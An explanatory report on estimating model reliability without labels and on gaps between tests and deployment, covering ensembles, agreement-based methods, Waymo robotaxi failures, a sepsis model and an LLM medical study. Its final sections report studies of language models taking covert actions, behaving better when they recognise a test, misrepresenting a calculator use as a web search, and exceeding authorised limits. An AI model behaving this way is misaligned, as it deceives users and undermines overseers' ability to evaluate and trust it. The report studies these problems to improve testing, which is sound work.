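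In an experiment with real models, Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems, then used up to five scoring models to choose among them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the average score of all five models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The best single scorer, chosen without access to the test problems, reached 7.5%, but its difference from the ensemble could be due to chance. Choosing by the lowest score or penalising disagreement gave 10.8%, which was not clearly better than the plain average.

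The ensemble had a clearer effect on the scores, overrating the chosen answers much less than single scorers did. It still failed to pick a correct answer for nearly three-quarters of the problems where one was available.

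## Using disagreement between models to estimate reliability without labels

After deployment, inputs arrive without correct answers. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a classifier was right about a patient, and a wildlife project may never label most of its photos. But an operator can run several models on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ.

If two classifiers give different answers to an input with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if f and g disagree on a share D of inputs,

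err(f) + err(g) ≥ D.

If two classifiers disagree on 12% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one of them errs on at least 6% of inputs. The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose five models split three to two on 10% of inputs and agree on the rest. At least two of the five are wrong on each split input, so the average error rate across the five is at least 4%.

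Full agreement between models doesn't prove that their answers are correct, because they may be making the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, comparing the answers of the Google and Writer models would reveal almost none of the errors on questions that both missed. The rate of disagreement does limit how far apart two models' error rates can be. If two models disagree on 12% of inputs and one is known to err on 5%, the other errs on between 7% and 17%.

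Estimating the error rate from disagreement requires an assumption about the errors. In 2021, Yiding Jiang and colleagues proposed using the disagreement rate between two copies of a network, trained with different random seeds, as the estimate. This works if a large collection of such copies is well calibrated. Suppose that for each photo in a group, 70% of the copies answer "dog" and 30% answer "cat". If the copies are well calibrated, 70% of these photos show dogs and the rest show cats. Two random copies disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A single random copy is also wrong 42% of the time, because it answers "dog" for a cat 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time and "cat" for a dog another 21%.

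However, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration usually gets worse on shifted data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested this estimate in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The estimate was off by an average of 4.8 percentage points on newly collected CIFAR-10 photos, 17.9 on product reviews and 24.4 on images of digits from other sources.

### Agreement on the line

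A developer could use accuracy on the line to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, but fitting the line normally takes labelled OOD data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit it without those labels. They tested hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts and plotted how often each pair of networks agreed on OOD data against how often it agreed on ID data. Where the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset. For satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

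The simplest version of their method has five steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled validation data.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often the two give the same answer on the ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b to these pairs.
4. Check how closely the pairs follow the line. If they scatter widely, don't trust the estimates.
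5. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

Suppose the three possible pairs of three models agree on 92%, 88% and 84% of ID inputs, and on 80%, 74% and 69% of OOD inputs. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.84 and an offset of about −0.34. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.84 × 1.28 − 0.34), or about 77%.

This version uses the OOD data only to fit the line, so two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate. A more refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others. For models f and g, it assumes that

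½ · [Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(g))] = Φ⁻¹(agr_OOD) + a · (½ · [Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) + Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(g))] − Φ⁻¹(agr_ID)),

where agr is the pair's agreement rate. The developer knows everything on the right-hand side. Two models give one equation with two unknown accuracies, but three models form three pairs and therefore give three equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the best fit.

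A developer who has trained only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on newly collected photos for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 for ImageNet. The method doesn't work for random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, because their agreement followed a different line from their accuracy. Baek and colleagues do not explain why the two lines match for neural networks.

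### Counting low-confidence answers

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only one model. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of ID validation examples below it equals the model's ID error rate. The share of OOD inputs below the same threshold is the estimated OOD error rate. Suppose a model gets 10% of validation examples wrong, and its confidence is below 62% on 10% of all validation examples. The threshold is then 62%. If 25% of the new inputs fall below it, ATC estimates an OOD error rate of 25%.

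The estimate is still correct if some answers below the threshold are right, as long as the same number of answers above it are wrong.

Baek and colleagues compared ATC with the refined version of their method. The table gives the average error of the estimated OOD accuracy in percentage points. R² measures how closely the agreement rates followed a line.

| OOD data | R² for agreement | Agreement on the line | ATC |
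|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 photos collected again | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10 photos from another new collection | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet photos collected again | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Photos from new camera traps | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

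ATC was least accurate for models with low OOD accuracy, which are the ones a developer most needs to identify. A developer could have told from the low R² in the last two rows that agreement on the line was less reliable there. Baek and colleagues write that their method still beat earlier ones in such cases, but on the camera-trap photos, using the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy did slightly better, with an error of 4.46 points.

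A high R² doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. On the second collection of CIFAR-10 photos, accuracy and agreement both followed nearly perfect lines, but the slopes were different (0.77 and 0.84) and the estimates were off by almost four points.

### Identical inputs, different error rates

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. A hypothetical classifier that flags every dark patch of tissue as tumour illustrates why. At the training hospitals, half of all patches contain tumour, and 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal patches are dark. The classifier therefore flags 60% of patches and has an error rate of 20%.

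At a new hospital, only 36% of patches are dark. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Tumours may be rarer but look the same as before (label shift). The share of patches with tumour must then be 10%, and the error rate is 28%, mostly because of dark normal patches.
- The hospital may stain its tissue differently or select different patches, while the chance of tumour in a dark patch and in a pale one stays the same (covariate shift). The error rate is then 17%.

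The unlabelled patches look the same in both cases, so each model gives the same answers with the same confidence, and each pair of models agrees just as often in one case as in the other. Only outside knowledge, such as the hospital's cancer rate, can show whether the classifier has become worse or better. For the same reason, the check in step 4 of Baek and colleagues' method can expose some failures but cannot prove that an estimate is right.

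Garg and colleagues also found large errors when the new data contained unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, as when a model that learned the category "bird" from parrots is tested on owls. In four tests of this kind, ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. The other methods they tested did worse.

### Twenty-nine shifted datasets

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten estimation methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by the rank correlation between the models' predicted and actual accuracy. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a negative value means the method tended to rank worse models higher. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

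The four best methods overall were agreement on the line, ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. Neighbourhood invariance measures a model's disagreement with itself by checking how often it gives the same answer to slightly altered copies of an input. COTT measures how far the model's predictions on the new data lie from the mix of true classes in the validation data. The last three columns show the rank correlation on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

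| Method | Datasets where effective | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Chest X-rays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement on the line | 20 of 29 | 0.47 | 0.16 | −0.53 |
| ATC | 19 of 29 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| COTT | 18 of 29 | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.85 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 15 of 27 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.79 |

Most of the ten methods worked on CIFAR-10 photos with artificial corruptions, the kind of data researchers had usually tested them on. None worked on either of the two camera-trap datasets. On the tumour slides, the agreement-on-the-line method had a correlation of −0.64, so a developer who used it to choose a model would probably have chosen a poor one.

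The three datasets in the right-hand columns test models only on the subgroup that they usually handle worst. In the hair-colour data, most blond people in the training photos are women, but the test photos show blond men. According to Yu and colleagues, models tend to classify these men as not blond with high confidence, because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. Such errors distort estimates based on confidence and on agreement, because a model that relies more on such a shortcut can be both more confident and more often wrong, and several models that rely on it will agree with one another.

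Garg and colleagues proved that, in a simplified problem, ATC still estimates accuracy correctly when a spurious correlation weakens or reverses. In that problem, the examples with a misleading feature produce exactly as many low-confidence correct answers as high-confidence wrong ones, so the two cancel in the estimate. A model that is confidently wrong about most blond men has too few low-confidence correct answers to offset its errors.

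The test photos of blond men also differ from the training data in that they all belong to one class. This is a particular problem for COTT, which assumes that the mix of classes changes little. To check whether testing on a single class was enough to cause the failures, Yu and colleagues tested five other methods, including ATC and agreement on the line, on one category at a time in a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. That collection has no strong spurious correlation between category and style. The methods' average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every category, which supports the view that spurious correlations caused much of the failure.

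A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still rank the models perfectly. That error matters more to a hospital deciding whether its one model is safe to use than to a developer choosing between models.

### Estimating which language models to trust

Agreement can also reveal which members of a group are most reliable. Suppose three models answer four-option questions, make errors independently and choose at random among the wrong options when they err. If models i and j have accuracies πᵢ and πⱼ, they agree on a share

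πᵢπⱼ + (1 − πᵢ)(1 − πⱼ)/3

of questions. There are three pairs and three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 61%, 49% and 43% of questions, the accuracies must be 85%, 70% and 55%.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, applied a version of this idea to nine openly available language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They adapted a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and estimated each model's reliability in repeated rounds:

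1. Start by assuming that every model is right 60% of the time.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities and the models' answers to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be correct.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reliabilities stop changing.

Each model's vote on a new question had a weight of ln(π · m/(1 − π)), where π is the model's estimated reliability and m is the number of candidate answers minus one. With four candidates, a reliability of 90% gives a weight of 3.3 and a reliability of 60% gives 1.5, so one model at 90% outvotes two at 60%. In the main experiment, each model answered eight times, and its weight was divided among its answers according to how often it gave them.

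The researchers estimated the reliabilities on half of 1,560 questions about general knowledge, science, everyday situations and school mathematics, then tested the combined answers on the other half.

| Method | Uses correct answers to set weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight answers per model | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | – | 75.0% |
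| Weights from measured accuracy | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

Weights based on agreement did about as well as weights based on measured accuracy, and the small difference could be due to chance. Most of the lead over the best single model came from the mathematics problems, on which that model was relatively weak. The 76.9% accuracy of the combined answers doesn't show that the estimated reliabilities were accurate, and Rozza and colleagues warn that these may not equal the models' true accuracies. Two similar methods they tested ranked the models almost perfectly but overestimated their accuracy by 10 and 14 points on average.

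Shared mistakes can cause such overestimates. Suppose that in the three-model example, the first model is right on 85% of questions. The other two are near-copies of each other, and each is right on 60%. The near-copies agree with each other on 90% of questions, and the first model agrees with each of them on 53%. The formula would then give an accuracy of about 95% for the near-copies and 55% for the first model.

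When two of the nine language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 40% of the time, at least 10 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent. Pairs with related pretraining were no more likely to do so than other pairs. Rozza and colleagues added shared wrong answers to their statistical model, but this lowered the accuracy of the combined answers by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

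The method was far too confident in the combined answer, averaging 99.1%, because it treats repeated and shared answers as independent evidence. A developer would have to recalibrate this confidence before using it to decide which answers to check. The estimation can also settle on a solution that rates the best models as the worst. With one answer per model, this always happened when the assumed starting reliability was 30% instead of 60%, and accuracy fell below 10%. A developer could notice this without labels, because the chosen answers would rarely match the majority's.

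### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An operator can also use disagreement on individual inputs. The system answers when its models mostly agree and otherwise abstains, passing the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers itself. Suppose five models vote on 1,000 inputs, with these results:

| Votes for the winning answer | Inputs | Wrong answers | Coverage if the system answers this row and those above | Error rate on answered inputs |
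|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 of 5 | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 120 | 24 | 92% | 4.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 80 | 36 | 100% | 7.6% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage shows how much human work each further reduction in errors requires. If disagreement gave no information about errors, the curve would be flat at 7.6%. Here the error rate falls to 2.0% when people take one case in five. This method can't reduce it further, because the models agree on the remaining 16 errors just as they do on the 784 correct answers. Drawing the curve requires labels, and a curve from familiar data may not hold after a shift. In a group such as the blond men, the models may be unanimous and wrong, so the system would answer cases it should pass to people.

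*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) proposes a measure aimed at language models' confident errors. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the operator measures how unlikely the text is under the second model or how uncertain that model's predictions are. This requires no labels and no new answer from the second model, but it will tend to miss errors that both models would make.

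Abstention moves work to people, who also make mistakes. If reviewers err on 10% of the 200 cases the system refers to them, they add 20 errors to the system's 16. The total of 36 is still less than half of the 76 errors the system would make alone.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Suppose the system receives 1,000 inputs a day, the models disagree on 200 of them, and staff can review all 200. If a new scanner raises the number of disagreements to 400, staff must delay half of those cases or accept the system's answers without review. The review workload therefore grows as the system becomes less reliable.

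Reviewers also need to check some of the cases where the models agree, since nothing else would reveal a shared mistake. At the error rate in the table, checking 50 randomly chosen unanimous answers a day would uncover one error on average and take up a quarter of the reviewers' capacity.

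## How test results compare with experience in deployment

A team that reviews doubtful cases can fall behind when one event makes many cases doubtful at once. This happened to the remote staff for Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars could cross junctions where the lights were out, but hundreds of them relied on the same staff.

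Deployed systems also fail because they meet conditions the tests left out, because people use them differently from how the testers did, or because the systems behave differently when they detect a test.

### Many cars asking for help at once

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

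Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the agencies that license robotaxis. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and some waited for replies at junctions where the lights were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

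The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some unrelated to dark lights, such as cars held up in congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. The Authority also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confuses stops with cars.

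According to the transportation authority, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

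Testing one car at one dark light would not have revealed this problem, however often Waymo repeated the test. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, and a staff of 20 is large enough about 99.99% of the time. If a blackout raises the share of time each car needs help to 10%, an average of 80 cars need it at once and most have to wait. Each car still manages alone 90% of the time, so its test results would look good. As with an ensemble, treating failures as independent leads to a large underestimate of the chance that many happen together.

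Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager told a city hearing in March that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask for help at traffic lights without power. This reduces the backlog by removing a safety check. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can do without the check, because remote workers had confirmed some of them. Even 7,000 unaided crossings without a crash would, by the 3/n rule, be compatible with a crash rate as high as one in about 2,300.

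Other events can still stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) cites a report that other robotaxis lined up behind one disabled car instead of driving around it.

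Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters after the blackout that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. The article, carried by the Cyprus Mail, also quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, which makes sense because a small fleet can operate for years without producing the load that a large one produces in an hour. A useful test would simulate the whole fleet with its remote staff and hotline. Outsiders can't easily run one, since Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car.

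### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo describes the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

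The car had detected the danger but responded wrongly, so a test that scored only whether it detected water would have counted this as a success. A test on slow streets might also have missed the fault, which affected roads with higher speed limits. Waymo's World Model can generate flooded streets, but its announcement does not establish that Waymo used such scenes to validate these cars.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles before it had a permanent repair. In the meantime, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy.

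Nine days after that letter, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, and another empty car got stuck on a flooded road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that the storm also held up "a handful" of other Waymo cars. Restricting where cars go works only if the company can predict which roads will flood, and a sudden storm may leave little time to do so. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that its San Antonio service had been paused since April.

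Waymo resumed its San Antonio service in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) describes new software meant to detect floodwater better and reroute the car, and alerts that respond faster to heavy rain. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that Waymo opened the service to all riders in October. It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy for the recall.

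Heavy rain caused problems for Waymo again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. One car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of road, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. If the cars stopped because they detected deep water, that was an improvement on April, although a stopped car can still block a street. If they drove into the water, the updates failed in at least these cases. Waymo suspended its service that day and suspended it again on 23 November before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

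### Repairs that did not cover every case

Waymo's cars also drove into closed lanes on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 such events. In April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

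Cars with the same software are even more alike than copies of a network trained with different random seeds. If an arrangement of cones misleads one car, it will probably mislead the next, so a single event may be the first of many. The shared software also lets a company fix a fault across the whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed an update on all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The problem continued after the June update. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. A separate recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions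 before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses also seems to have been incomplete. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off before the driver had switched off the lights or folded in the stop sign. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district recorded at least five more violations after the company said it had fixed the fault. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

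The update may have helped despite that count. If the cars drove ten times as far after the update as before it, they could have committed more violations in total even if the rate per mile had fallen by 80%. To measure the effect, engineers would need to know how often the cars met stopped buses before and after the change. The later violations do show, however, that whatever tests Waymo ran on the repair missed some situations that occur on ordinary school days.

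### Waymo's crash record

These failures are compatible with Waymo's claim, based on its own comparison, that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. According to BGR, the company's figures in late 2025 showed 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* cites later Waymo data, covering 170 million miles, in which its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which is also a reduction of about 92%.

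Outside evidence is more limited. The newspaper also analysed incident data collected by the federal regulator and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. This supports the claim that serious harm is uncommon, but it does not test the comparison with human drivers, which would require data on crashes per mile for people driving on similar roads in similar conditions.

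An injury rate also leaves out most of the harm from the blackout. It does not count a robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without crashing, or an empty car that ends up in a creek. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents involving closed freeway lanes that led to its November recall.

Rare conditions have little effect on the overall crash rate, even when they cause crashes. If one mile in a million is on a flooded road and the crash rate there is 100 times as high as elsewhere, flooded roads raise the overall rate by only about 0.01%. A city can use the overall rate to decide whether robotaxis make ordinary travel safer, but its emergency planners need to know what the cars do in a flood.

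Waymo suspends service in bad weather, which reduces the danger to passengers but also removes difficult miles from its record. A fair comparison with human drivers would exclude their crashes in the same storms.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

An influential example comes from medicine, before language models were widely used. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

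The researchers measured the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. This probability is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63.

At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed it. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics, so it identified few patients whom doctors would otherwise have treated late.

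The two evaluations defined sepsis differently, so the change of hospital does not explain all of the lower score. A definition based on billing codes, for example, can miss patients who meet the clinical criteria. Such differences make it hard to compare a developer's figure with an outside evaluator's, but a hospital still has to choose the definition that fits its purpose.

A model's test results can also depend on when it makes its predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how well Epic's model predicted sepsis at different points in a hospital stay. The model performed close to chance once predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis were excluded. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and treatment, and the model can score well by detecting those orders in the record. Like the chest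 tube in images of collapsed lungs, this signal arrives too late to help with the diagnosis, and a test at another hospital may not reveal that the model relies on it.

Epic later revised the model. The medical news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had changed its definition of sepsis onset and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe only the original model.

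### When people use the model

A language model may be able to give the right answer and still fail to help its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom doctors' written descriptions of medical situations. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

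The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

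People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, so this result can't be due to differences between people who choose to use chatbots and people who don't.

Some participants left out symptoms that the model needed, and some did not adopt a correct suggestion in its reply. These failures compound. If a model mentions a relevant condition in 70% of conversations and users include it in their final answer in half of those conversations, the success rate is 35%, even though the model would nearly always succeed with the full description.

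Two kinds of test without human participants did not predict the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions were a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated users did better than the real ones. Simulated users tend to describe symptoms completely and read the whole reply, so this test misses much of what goes wrong with real users.

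The participants were reading about imaginary symptoms, and a person in real pain might describe it better or worse. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may recover some of the missing information by asking more questions before answering. Their higher exam scores would not show that they do this, so developers would need to repeat the study with people.

### Models that recognise a test

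All these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same in a test as it would in deployment under the same conditions. A language model may behave differently, because test prompts often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausible company or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to consider written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

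But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became less common if the model treated the situation as a test and more common if it treated the situation as real. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in deployment.

Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

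a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

Suppose a model's failure rate is 0.1% when it recognises a test (r₁) and 2% when it does not (r₀), and it recognises 60% of tests (a). The measured failure rate is 0.86%, but if the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in deployment is 2%. If further training raises a to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.29% while the rate in deployment stays at 2%.

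Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough estimate of a, since a model can respond to clues without writing about them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it both counted such mentions and examined the model's internal activity. According to the system card, the company's report on its tests, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model's bad behaviour increased in some cases. Suppressing this activity can also disturb other processing in the model, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

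Developers can also build tests from real use. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations that take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have a new model write that reply instead. The new model recognised these as tests much less often than it did artificial scenarios. The method also revealed an unexpected fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information.

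Past conversations leave out new kinds of use and can't show how a user would have responded to the new reply. Agents are harder to test this way because a realistic replay must also reproduce the websites, files and other programs that the agent could change.

### When a test stops a release

Tests sometimes prevent a deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

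The failure shows that the model can exceed its authority under at least some conditions, but not how often it would in ordinary use. A model may also break a rule because it has inferred that the test scenario isn't real.

OpenAI's decision also makes the test's prediction hard to check, since the public never used the model. A similar problem affects any attempt to judge testing by incidents after release. If tests catch 90 of 100 dangerous faults and developers repair them or cancel the release, only the other ten can cause incidents, so an investigator who studies incidents will find that the tests failed every time. Mistakenly failing a safe model is also hard to detect, because a model that never reaches users has no record of use to show that the test was badly designed.
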